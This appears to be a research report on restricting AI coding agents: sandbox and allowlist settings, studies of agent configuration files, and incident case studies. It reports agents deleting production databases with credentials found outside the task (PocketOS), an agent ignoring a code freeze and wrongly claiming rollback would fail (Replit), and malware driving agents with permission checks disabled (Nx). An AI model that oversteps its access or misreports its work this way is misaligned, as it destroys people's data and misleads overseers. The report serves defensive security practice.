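Docker's sandbox blocks requests to sites that aren't on its allowlist and asks the user for approval, unless the user has chosen open access. Local Codex can also ask when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI lets companies send eligible approval requests to a reviewing model instead of the developer. These prompts make a strict allowlist easier to work with, but they bring back approval fatigue.

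In Claude Code's local sandbox, the response depends on the permission mode. No domain is on the allowlist at first. If a command tries to reach a new host, then:

- in manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer
- in auto mode, it checks the host against the domains permitted for that command
- in "don't ask" mode, it refuses
- with all prompts bypassed, it allows the connection.

With prompts bypassed, the sandbox alone would not stop a command from contacting an attacker's server. A strict-allowlist setting makes Claude Code refuse unlisted hosts in every mode.

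When an agent runs unattended, refusing an action works better than asking for approval, because nobody is there to answer. Recent versions of Claude Code have a setting that denies any action that would otherwise wait for a person's approval, and the agent then looks for another way to continue.

### Who can change the settings

In Codex, an administrator can set defaults, which developers can override, and requirements, which they can't. OpenAI's own configuration has a one-line requirement that permits only the read-only and project-writing sandbox modes, which rules out "full access", the mode with no sandbox. Because Codex starts with its sandbox on, the administrator only has to stop people from turning it off.

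A company can put the requirements in a system file on each machine. If a developer's setting conflicts with them, Codex uses the nearest permitted value and notifies the developer (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Network Security*). OpenAI says that on the Business and Enterprise plans, Codex can also fetch requirements from the company's account. A small firm can therefore apply them without device-management software.

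GitLab has a strict mode in which projects can block more domains but cannot permit more. Claude Code's cloud sessions offer less control. An owner of the company account can create a shared environment with a standard domain list, but can't impose that list on environments employees create for themselves.

### A minimal managed configuration

Managed settings are tool settings imposed by an administrator that a developer cannot override. Claude Code needs more of them than Codex because its sandbox starts off. The retailer could use the following file for developers who work on its web shop:

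```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)",
      "Read(~/.aws/**)",
      "Read(./.env)"
    ],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "allowManagedReadPathsOnly": true
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"],
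      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true
    }
  }
}
```

- **`deny`** blocks the developer's SSH keys, Amazon credentials and the shop's password file. Claude Code applies these rules to its own file tools and also adds them to the sandbox, so the retailer doesn't have to write each one twice.
- **`disableBypassPermissionsMode`** stops developers from switching off all permission checks.
- **`enabled`** turns on the sandbox for shell commands.
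- **`failIfUnavailable`** makes Claude Code exit at startup if the machine cannot run the sandbox.
- **`allowUnsandboxedCommands`**, when false, stops the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox.
- **`allowManagedReadPathsOnly`** prevents developers from reopening a blocked path to sandboxed commands through their own settings.
- **`allowedDomains`** permits connections to npm's registry. As in the Codex policy, the model's address does not have to be here.
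- **`allowManagedDomainsOnly`** ignores any domains that developers add, and refuses unlisted hosts without asking.

The `deny` list protects only the locations on it. Anthropic also documents a stricter setup that blocks the whole home directory except for one work folder, but this can break tools that keep their settings elsewhere in the home directory.

Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* gives the file's location on each operating system, such as `/etc/claude-code/managed-settings.json` on Linux. After installing the file, the administrator can type `/status` in Claude Code to check that the policy has loaded. On Team and Enterprise plans, the company can instead enter the policy in Anthropic's web console. Claude Code fetches it at startup and checks for changes every hour.

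A company should set its policy in either the console or the file. If it uses both, Claude Code by default follows the console and ignores most of the file without showing a warning. Someone who later sets one unrelated option in the console could therefore switch off much of the file's policy. The `/status` command lists any source that Claude Code has skipped.

The sandbox does not support Windows directly, so Claude Code will not start there with `failIfUnavailable` on. Windows developers would have to run it in WSL2, a Linux environment within Windows. The file also has no effect on Anthropic's cloud sessions, which don't read settings from the developer's machine.

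Tool servers, hooks and web fetching remain outside the sandbox. Developers can also exempt commands from the sandbox in their personal settings, and Anthropic offers no way to lock that list. Under this policy, Claude Code ignores such lists in a project's own files, so a hostile repository can't use them to escape. The policy therefore protects an honest developer from an agent's mistakes and many hostile instructions, but it doesn't stop a developer who is determined to avoid the sandbox.

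## What do ordinary companies actually configure?

Vendors publish their default settings, but few companies publish the settings they choose. The evidence comes from settings files in public code repositories, surveys, and companies' descriptions of their own practice. None of the studies found so far measures how many companies restrict where their coding agents can connect.

### Settings files in public repositories

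Some projects store an agent's settings alongside the code, so researchers can collect them from GitHub. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 10,008 public repositories and found 6,145 agent configuration files in 846 of them. Only 31 of these files (0.5%) declared which tools or actions the agent could use. By comparison, 33% of the files that define automated builds in GitHub Actions declared permissions.

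The 0.5% is a poor guide to how many projects limit their agents. Madatha calls it indicative, because there were so few matches that a handful of errors would change the rate. The sample also leaves out Codex's configuration folder and mixes settings with written instructions, such as CLAUDE.md files, where a developer would not normally set permissions.

The study has firmer evidence that people copy configuration files between projects. After allowing for forks (copies of a whole project), about 10% of the files exactly matched a file in another repository. A company that copies a template also copies whatever permissions it grants. However, four-fifths of the files counted define builds, so the rate for agent files alone could be quite different.

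*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined more elaborate setups. The researchers, from the software company Red Hat, started with 9,295 candidate repositories and excluded some, including those that held only instruction files. That left 3,171 repositories, of which 511 were collections of skills (reusable instructions for particular tasks). The other 2,660 were setups that combined at least two kinds of component, such as skills, hooks and tool servers. The researchers scanned these setups for three security conditions.

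| Condition | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with that kind of component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server without a fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Skill that pre-approves broad use of tools | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| At least one of these | 409 | 15.4% | |

If the settings name a tool server without a version, the agent may later download and run different code from what the team first tried. In Claude Code, that code would run outside the command sandbox. A broad permission might let the agent run any Python program without asking.

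The other 84.6% of setups did not necessarily have strict limits. Kapner and colleagues scanned the files for risky entries but did not check whether anyone had turned on a sandbox or restricted the network. They also did not measure what the agents could do once running.

Personal settings are looser than shared ones. When a developer tells Claude Code to stop asking about a command, it saves that choice in a local file that developers normally keep out of the shared project. UpGuard (2026), a security company, found 18,470 such files that people had published. In 21.3% of them, the agent could, without asking, run any curl command; curl is a program that can download from or upload to any address. In 14.5%, it could run any Python program without asking, and in 22.2% it could delete files without asking. Only 1.1% contained a rule that denied anything.

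These files are closer to what happens on a laptop, but people who publish their local settings may be less careful than most, and many of the projects may be hobbies. UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), also overstates the result, because the study counted files and one developer can have several. In addition, a rule that allows curl doesn't grant unrestricted access if a sandbox or firewall still limits the connection.

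UpGuard also warned about `find`, a file-search program that 29% of the files allowed, because it can start other programs. Kapner and colleagues initially made the same assumption, but withdrew 62 findings after learning from Anthropic's documentation that a general permission for `find` does not automatically approve using it to start other programs.

UpGuard published its counts in January 2026, before auto mode became Claude Code's default. Developers now see fewer prompts and have less reason to write such rules, so a new sample could give quite different counts.

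### What public files leave out

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent settings file in a project shows that somebody set up the agent there at least once. The file doesn't show which settings apply when the agent runs.

The retailer's managed settings for Claude Code would be missing from all three studies, because the file is in a system folder on each developer's machine. An administrator can also turn off auto mode for an organisation without changing any project. Firewalls, proxies and virtual machines show up in a repository only if a team keeps their configuration there. Most companies' code is also private.

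Scans of public project files also miss permissive settings. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a project's settings cannot start Claude Code in auto mode or with all prompts bypassed. Developers choose those modes on the command line or in their own settings, so a scan would not detect the quarter of interactive sessions that Anthropic found running with prompts bypassed.

Repository studies therefore miss both strict company policies and careless personal habits. Without knowing which is more common, nobody can correct the published rates to estimate what companies do.

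### Surveys about AI in general

Surveys can cover settings that never reach a public repository, but most of the large ones cover AI or agents in general. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Its press release, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), reports that only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

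The press release says that 53% of organisations have had agents exceed their permissions. The survey's summary, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), specifies that this happened "occasionally or sometimes". Zenity's chief executive called violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which counts everyone who didn't answer "never" as having routine violations.

Respondents could only report violations that somebody noticed. Only 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, so some "never" answers may come from companies that weren't looking. A customer-service agent that opens the wrong record could also count the same as a coding agent that uploads source code, and only 34% of respondents reported agent use in engineering. The result gives security teams a reason to check what their agents do, but it doesn't show what limits those agents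 had.

The 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, has the same weakness for this purpose. It drew 536 responses from practitioners, and 63% said they could not see where AI was running or what it could reach. That figure comes from Backslash Security's *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026), a page promoting the report. Backslash sponsored the survey and sells a product that finds AI tools on company machines. The page describes the same result in two ways, as what AI "can reach" and as what it "exposes". Someone who knows about every agent but not its network access might answer the two versions differently.

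SANS also put some questions to 57 chief information security officers. Half of them said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme, compared with 36% of the practitioners, who were asked the same question in the same words. Some of that gap could be chance because so few officers were surveyed, but it is still a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask only executives what their company enforces.

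Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security vendor Netskope distributes, covers enforcement more directly. Of its respondents, 31% relied mainly on written policies and employees' compliance, and another 11% had nothing in place. Only 23% enforced AI security as actions happened. These answers again cover all kinds of AI.

Only 25% of the organisations in that report said agents could write to their code repositories, which seems low. In a March 2026 survey for the security company Black Duck, reported by CyberMaterial, 97% of 831 software engineers and operations specialists used AI coding tools. Some of those tools only suggest code, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The security teams may also have been thinking of other agents, or not have known what their developers were running.

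### Surveys about coding agents

Developer surveys cover coding agents directly, but most count people rather than companies. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026), a study from two American universities, surveyed 203 users in August and September 2026. The researchers discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast.

Among the remaining respondents, 53% restricted the agent's access, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 20% logged or audited what the agent did. "Restricted" could refer to files, credentials or the network, and the survey did not ask about allowlists. It found that 36% often let the agent use the internet, outside APIs or connected tools without close review, the highest rate among the seven types of action in the survey.

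The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the others did. Personal habit seemed to matter more than the task. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave the agent, while the kind of work explained 2%. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions together. A third of the respondents were freelancers or independent developers, so we can't tell from the results how many employers have already done this.

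*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) comes closest to measuring how many users isolate their coding agents. Of the 68 users surveyed, 26 (38%) were running their agents in an isolated environment, seven had stopped doing so and 35 had never tried it. Prasakis recruited them mainly through professional contacts, a Zurich startup community and Georgia Tech, and describes the survey as informal. A third worked in security, so typical developers may well isolate their agents less often. Even a random sample of this size would have a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 50%.

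Isolation is also hard to count from these answers. Among the 35 who had never used an isolated environment, 21 had never considered one, but seven said their coding tool's built-in sandbox was enough. If those seven had the sandbox turned on, then 33 of the 68 users, or nearly half, had some isolation. Their agents might still have had open internet access. Docker Sandboxes, the most common choice among current users, offers open access as an option.

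Small differences in how a survey question is worded can greatly change the result. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 67% of 115 software practitioners said they checked the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of actions, while only 20% in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited the agent's actions. The surveys sampled different people, but they also asked about different practices. Many developers read the agent's account on the screen, but far fewer keep a record that someone could examine after a leak.

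In Coder's *What 100 Engineering Teams Revealed About AI Maturity* (2026), 31% of the 100 organisations that completed the company's self-assessment had organisation-wide governance of AI or something more advanced, and 44% were running limited pilots under initial policies. Coder sells managed environments for developers and agents, and the organisations chose to take the assessment. "Governance" can also mean a written policy with no technical enforcement.

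Measuring developers' machines directly avoids some of these problems. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 43% of developers ran at least two AI coding tools and 51% had at least one tool server. A company that restricts only Claude Code may therefore leave another agent on the same laptop unrestricted. Snyk's published findings cover what people had installed, but not sandboxes or outbound connections. Snyk also sells security products for this market, and its sample includes early users of one of them.

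### What companies say about themselves

First-hand accounts, such as those from Stripe, V7 and INNOQ, include details about network limits that surveys lack. Heberling's account shows that a team with only one operations engineer can also set useful limits.

Setups are harder to classify because they change over time. Before installing the proxy, the INNOQ developer ran agents in a virtual machine that kept them away from private files. But the machine could send requests to any address, so the developer approved each connection by hand in Codex or Claude Code. That setup would have counted as isolated in Prasakis's survey, even though a tired developer could have approved a harmful upload.

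Company handbooks describe what staff are supposed to do. The German company cusy writes in *Sandboxing* (2026) that it builds its own sandbox when an agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The sandbox restricts the agent's file access, network connections and use of computing resources. The rule is sensible, but to copy it, another company would need details such as INNOQ's list of hosts. The guides from Cambridge and Vermont are more specific, though they can't show how many employees follow them.

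Some companies build their own agents. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes one that the technology company Zup Innovation developed for its software teams. The paper discusses how to apply safety rules consistently across the agent's tools and how to extend trust to it gradually. A company that buys an agent can apply similar rules through the agent's settings, but it can't redesign the tools.

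Well-known developers disagree about whether agents need limits. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) compares what several of them have written. One considers a sandbox the only credible solution. Another, Steinberger, gives the coding agent access to a whole folder of projects and describes a separate assistant with full access to "everything on all my computers". Employees who follow these developers could copy either approach.

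Companies that write about their setups are unlikely to be typical. A firm that uses the default settings has little to write about, and one that has had a leak may prefer not to disclose it. Most of these accounts come from technology companies, and none comes from a retailer or a hospital. They show that a company can restrict its agents and still get useful work from them, but not how common that is.

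### What a sound measurement would ask

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53% of respondents reported restricting an agent's access. That is a rough upper limit for deliberate egress control, and the true share is probably much lower, because restricting the network is only one way to restrict access. Some agents have limited network access even though nobody configured it. Half of the respondents used Codex, whose local sandbox blocks the network by default, and a developer who left that setting alone might not report having restricted anything.

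A sound study would therefore ask what an agent can reach, as well as what the company has configured. It would need a random sample of companies that includes small ones. NetFoundry's *2026 State of Secure AI Access* (2026), for example, surveyed 200 security and technology chiefs, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. To estimate a percentage to within five points, a survey needs about 385 randomly chosen companies, and it needs that many in each size group to compare small firms with large ones at the same precision. Both an administrator and a developer at each company should answer these questions:

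- Do coding agents run on laptops, in a vendor's cloud, on build servers or in several of these places?
- In each place, can a command that the agent starts connect to an address that nobody has approved?
- Does the coding tool, a virtual machine or a company firewall enforce the limit?
- Does the limit also cover tool servers, hooks and web fetching?
- Can a developer add destinations or turn the limit off?
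- If the sandbox fails to start, does the agent stop or carry on without it?
- What share of last month's agent sessions ran under the limit?

Some people will answer these questions wrongly in good faith, because a sandbox can fail without anyone noticing. The researchers could ask each company to run a script inside an agent session that checks whether the limit works. Comparing the results with the answers would show how often companies wrongly believe a limit works.

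Vendors such as Anthropic could supply part of the answer sooner by publishing the share of company accounts, by company size, that turn on the sandbox and impose a list of domains. Those figures would understate how many companies restrict their agents, because they would leave out firewalls and virtual machines that vendors cannot detect.

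## What incidents have companies had, and which limits would have mattered?

In most of the incidents companies have made public, the agent destroyed data while trying to finish an ordinary task, without anyone attacking it. It used access somebody had given it or left within its reach. Narrower credentials and separate backups would have helped in more of these cases than network limits would. Fewer attacks are on record, but network limits matter more in some of them.

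### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion of the company's database in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

PocketOS was running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor on a routine task in its staging environment, which Railway hosted. When the agent hit a credential mismatch, it looked for another credential and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it allowed any action in the account.

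The agent then sent Railway's API a single request to delete a storage volume, which held the production database. The API required no confirmation, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The backups visible to PocketOS also disappeared, and the newest copy the company could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect vehicles from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane put the old copy into service and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On Sunday, Railway restored the missing data from separate disaster backups that it keeps offsite.

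Press reports differ on the date of the deletion because Crane posted about it the next day, Saturday, 25 April 2026. Crane wrote that it happened "yesterday afternoon", and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page both give the date as Friday, 24 April. The "30 hours" in many reports is roughly how long Crane had been waiting for an answer from Railway when the post went up. It is not the length of an outage, because the rental firms were already working from the old copy by then.

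Accounts of the recovery conflict because some rely on that first post, which says that three months of reservations are gone. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-summarized entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". But Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the customer has all of it back. The later account is more credible because the customer and the supplier agree on it.

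Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Those 30 minutes began when Cooper and Crane made direct contact. Crane had first alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, so PocketOS waited about two days for data that Railway had all along.

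### Who PocketOS and its suppliers blamed

Crane blamed both suppliers. Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, and the project had its own safety rules, but neither stopped the agent. Crane also cited a December 2025 case in which an agent in Cursor's Plan Mode kept running commands after the user told it to stop. Plan Mode is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves, and a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in it.

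Such instructions are hard to write. One of the rules that the PocketOS agent later quoted prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. The agent's request to a hosting provider was not a Git command, so the rule did not literally cover it, although the rule's purpose was clear enough.

Crane says that Railway's API deleted production data without confirmation, that the backups were stored with the data, and that every token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab disputes the last point because Railway did offer tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make clear which one to choose. Cooper puts more of the blame on the customer, saying that a "rogue customer AI" used a fully permissioned token to call an old part of the API that lacked delayed deletion.

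Cursor does not seem to have commented publicly in the days after the deletion. ABC News asked for comment and quoted no reply, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane's view of Railway softened after the recovery. Crane told ABC News that PocketOS would keep using AI every day, adding, "I thought we were protected."

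The reason for the agent's deletion request is the least certain part of the incident. Futurism notes that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation, which was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible reason that was not the actual cause. Railway's account independently confirms the token, the request and the immediate deletion, which are the facts that matter for choosing limits.

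### Would an egress allowlist have saved the database?

An allowlist would have helped only if it left out Railway's API. If the agent had to deploy to staging or read Railway's logs, the company would have put the API on the list, and the proxy would have forwarded the deletion like any other request. Abdelwahab says Railway's server also handled the deletion as it would a request from a person's command line or a build server.

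PocketOS could have arranged the work so that the agent didn't need the API. The agent could have edited the code and opened a pull request, and a build server with its own token could have deployed the change to staging. A default-deny rule would then have blocked the agent's connection to the API, even if the agent had the token. But the API's address ends in `railway.app`, so an exception for everything under that domain would have allowed the connection.

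A rule that also checks which program is connecting could have allowed Railway's command-line client and blocked curl, which the agent used. The agent might then have tried the client with the same token. A decrypting proxy could have looked for `volumeDelete` in the request, but someone would have had to anticipate that danger.

Other limits would have been more dependable. A token that worked only in the staging environment could not have deleted a production volume. Blocking access to the file that held the token might also have worked. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether that file was inside the project folder, where most default settings would have let the agent read it. Crane also doesn't say in the post whether the agent had to ask before running shell commands, so it is hard to tell whether an approval prompt failed or never appeared.

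If Railway's 48-hour delay had already covered the API, the deletion would have caused only a short interruption. Abdelwahab's assurance that "this issue can't happen moving forward" holds only for whole volumes. In the Railway support forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a science-education business says a command erased the tables inside its database and asks for the kind of help PocketOS got. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS had lost a volume through Railway's own API.

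### Replit and SaaStr

Replit lets people build applications by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, tried it in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment.

SaaStr says the agent had direct access to the production database during development. It accepts some of the blame because it had never considered that the preview and development versions of its application might share a database. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. When some database queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands on live business data.

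The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025), and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the company might have given up data it could still restore. After an incident like this, a person should check the backups directly and stop the agent from working on the database in the meantime.

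Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund and an investigation. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically. It also improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking the live application. Masad said staging environments were in progress, and The Stack also quotes an assurance that backups allowed a "one-click restore" of a whole project.

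Separating the databases is the most important of these changes because it still works when the agent ignores an instruction. Masad said it would prevent such deletions "categorically", but that is true only while the agent has no credential for the production database. Someone may well give the agent one later when asking it to fix a live customer record.

An egress allowlist would not have helped here, because the agent had been given access to the production database. SaaStr also could not have put its own firewall inside Replit's service. A small company that builds on such a platform depends on the vendor to keep the development and live versions separate, so it should test that separation before entering customer data, for example by creating a harmless record in the development version and checking whether it appears in the live one.

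### Three deletions later in 2026

Reports of similar accidents continued after PocketOS, although few details are public. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, Antipov (2026) reported for the Russian site SecurityLab that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data. Antipov describes the case as a lesson in the danger of unrestricted rights. If the agent's credential had worked only on the test database, its command would have failed on the production one.

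*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Nobody could have stopped the command in time to save most of them. A sandbox that allows writing only in the project folder would have protected everything outside that folder. If the deleted files were inside it, the user would have needed a backup somewhere the agent could not write.

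The most damaging of the three incidents, if the report is right, was the loss of a finished television season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says that an agent given access to the production server deleted the season, so months of work were lost and the show could not air. Read-only access to the finished episodes would have prevented this if the agent's task did not include changing them. An offline copy would have protected the season whatever the task was.

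### Attacks that used developers' agents

In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a build tool that many JavaScript projects use. Installing one started a program that searched the developer's machine for keys, passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. If the program found a command-line agent such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q, it also ran that agent with permission checks turned off and prompted it to look for sensitive files. The program then uploaded the results to public repositories it created in the victims' GitHub accounts.

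The hostile program already had the developer's permissions, so the agent made its search more flexible but gave it no new access. Restricting only the agent would have left most of the danger in place, so the installation itself needed to run in a sandbox.

The retailer's agent could easily encounter this kind of attack, since its job is to upgrade libraries. The example policy for Codex would have kept a hostile package from reading the developer's SSH keys or uploading anything to GitHub. If GitHub had been on the allowlist, stopping the upload would have required a proxy that decrypts traffic and allows access only to the company's own repositories. Neither control would protect a developer who installed the same package by hand outside the sandbox.

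A month earlier, somebody had slipped a prompt instructing the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q's extension for the VS Code editor. Amazon said that an error kept the code from working and that no customer resources were affected. If it had worked, the damage would have depended on what the agent could access. An allowlist would have done little for a company whose agent needs to reach Amazon's cloud, but a read-only cloud role would have protected the resources there.

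### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Their route passed through an AI tool that belonged to Binance itself.

The preparations began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team searched online for a popular AI coding tool. Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews* reports that the engineer instead downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that installs software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers knew who worked with whom.

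In September, the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews for an invented company, followed by a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs Binance's transactions.

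The script emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, within four minutes. The thieves were still removing funds nearly four hours after the first theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. It also rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

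It is unclear how much the AI tool contributed. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal says the attackers used the tool "as part of reaching two more engineers' computers". That could mean the tool ran commands on those computers, supplied credentials, or only helped the attackers find a way in. Segal says every other step was conventional, including reusing credentials and using an overly broad permission to deploy software.

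If the tool could connect to other engineers' machines, network segmentation would have been the natural defence, because a tool that answers questions about code doesn't need to reach a wallet developer's laptop. If the tool exposed credentials, the company needed to give it an identity with fewer rights. Either way, the final theft also required access to the signing service, where requiring a second person to approve new scripts might have stopped it.

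Segal recommends running a stranger's code only in a disposable virtual machine and says this "removes the entire attack". It would probably have contained the coding test, but the claim is too broad for the whole campaign, because the first engineer wanted the software on a work computer and had no reason to treat Homebrew as a stranger's code. A company could reduce that risk by offering approved coding tools from an internal site, so employees don't have to search for them.

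### When the company's own agent is the intruder

An employee can also direct an agent at someone else's systems. In November 2026, an engineer at Railway admitted testing AI agents on Primcloud, a rival cloud platform. Primcloud's founder says the agents looked for customers' secrets and scanned Primcloud's network (Waqas, 2026, *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform*). No data was lost.

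A default-deny rule on the machine running the agents would have blocked them unless somebody had permitted Primcloud's address. The engineer might have had the authority to permit it, but asking a colleague to add a competitor's address would at least have prompted a discussion. Primcloud had to rely on its own segmentation to keep one customer's programs away from another's secrets.

### Incidents compared with limits

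The judgements below assume that the company had set up each limit correctly. They are less certain for the incidents with few public details.

| Incident | Network limit | File limit | Credential limit | Backup or delayed deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Only if the agent had no need for Railway's API | Yes, if it hid the token | Yes, a token for staging only | Yes, and an offsite copy did restore the data |
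| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | No | No | Yes, with separate databases | Yes, and SaaStr did recover its data |
| Test and production confused, July 2026 | Yes, if it blocked the production database | Only if it hid a production credential | Yes, test access only | Partly |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | No | Yes, outside the project | No | Yes, if the agent could not reach the copy |
| Television season, October 2026 | Only if the task did not need the server | Yes, read-only episodes | Yes, if it denied deletion | Yes, with an offline copy |
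| Nx, August 2025 | Yes, unless GitHub was open to any account | Yes, around the installation | Partly, by keeping keys off the machine | No |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 (no damage) | Little, if the agent needed Amazon's cloud | Yes, for local files | Yes, for cloud resources | Yes |
| Binance, October 2026 | Probably, between employees' machines | Unclear | Probably | No |
| Primcloud, November 2026 (no data lost) | Yes, on the machine running the agents | No | No | No |

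Backups would have helped in every case of accidental deletion, even when the company had not foreseen what the agent might do. They do not help against theft, because the thief still has a copy after the company restores its data. Credential limits help against both deletion and theft, but the company first has to find any forgotten tokens.

A small firm that has done none of this could start by copying its important data to an account that no agent can reach, and then search its developers' machines for long-lived tokens. This order differs from NVIDIA's ranking, which is better suited to preventing theft than accidents.

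### Why the public record is a poor guide to risk

The table probably understates the value of egress control, because companies are less likely to report data theft than deletions. Theft can go unnoticed, and a company that discovers it may keep quiet. Deletions are easy to notice, and a founder whose customers are waiting at a rental desk has reason to complain publicly.

The public record also leaves out most cases in which a limit worked. When a proxy refuses a connection or a production database rejects a staging token, the agent tries something else and the event usually goes unreported. Frontier labs have reported agents getting around restrictions during testing, but those tests often involve unreleased models or access that an ordinary company would not grant.

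Publicity may even affect whether a company recovers its data. Leib reports that Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and PocketOS got its data back. Eleven days before PocketOS's deletion, another Railway customer had lost a volume and asked for any remaining copy. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The technical details of the two cases may have differed, and it is unclear from the thread whether an agent was involved. Still, a company should not count on recovering its data as PocketOS did.

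Incident databases have the same problems because they rely largely on press coverage. The AI Incident Database's PocketOS entry is based on three reports, and the OECD's version kept the early claim of data loss. Counting their entries would measure how much journalists write about agents as well as how often agents cause harm.

The largest gap in the evidence is the number of companies or agent sessions in which an incident could have happened. A hundred serious deletions in a year would be one for every thousand companies if 100,000 companies used agents, but one for every ten thousand if a million did. Nobody has published a reliable figure for either number. Engineers were also deleting production databases by accident long before they used agents, but there is no good comparison between the two.

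A company can collect better figures about itself by recording how many agent sessions it runs, how many requests the proxy refuses and how often someone has to restore a file. It will then learn within a few months which limits its own agents run into.

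## What does isolation cost in completed work and money?

Limits that keep an agent from deleting a database can also keep it from finishing a task. The most detailed measurement of this effect is Boundary-Bench, a test published in August 2026. Every agent it covered completed less work and cost more to run under a strict policy. The test provides much less information about the effect of network limits alone, and it did not measure staff time.

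### How the test worked

Davidovich and colleagues took the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a collection of jobs for an agent to do at a command line. They gave them to 12 combinations of model and harness. Each combination tried every task three times under each of three policies:

- **Open:** the agent has administrator rights, unrestricted internet access and a writable file system.
- **No administrator rights:** the agent runs as an ordinary user, and nothing else changes.
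- **Full policy:** the agent also has to use a proxy with a 205-domain allowlist, can write only to its workspace and a few temporary and settings folders, and has no way to regain privileges.

The operating system enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them. A limit showed up only as an ordinary error when a command failed, such as a 403 from the proxy. After each run, a program checked whether the task was done.

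The costs below are the average model bill for one pass through all 89 tasks.

| Model and harness | Success, open | Success, no administrator rights | Success, full policy | Cost, open | Cost, full policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $45.59 | $58.88 |
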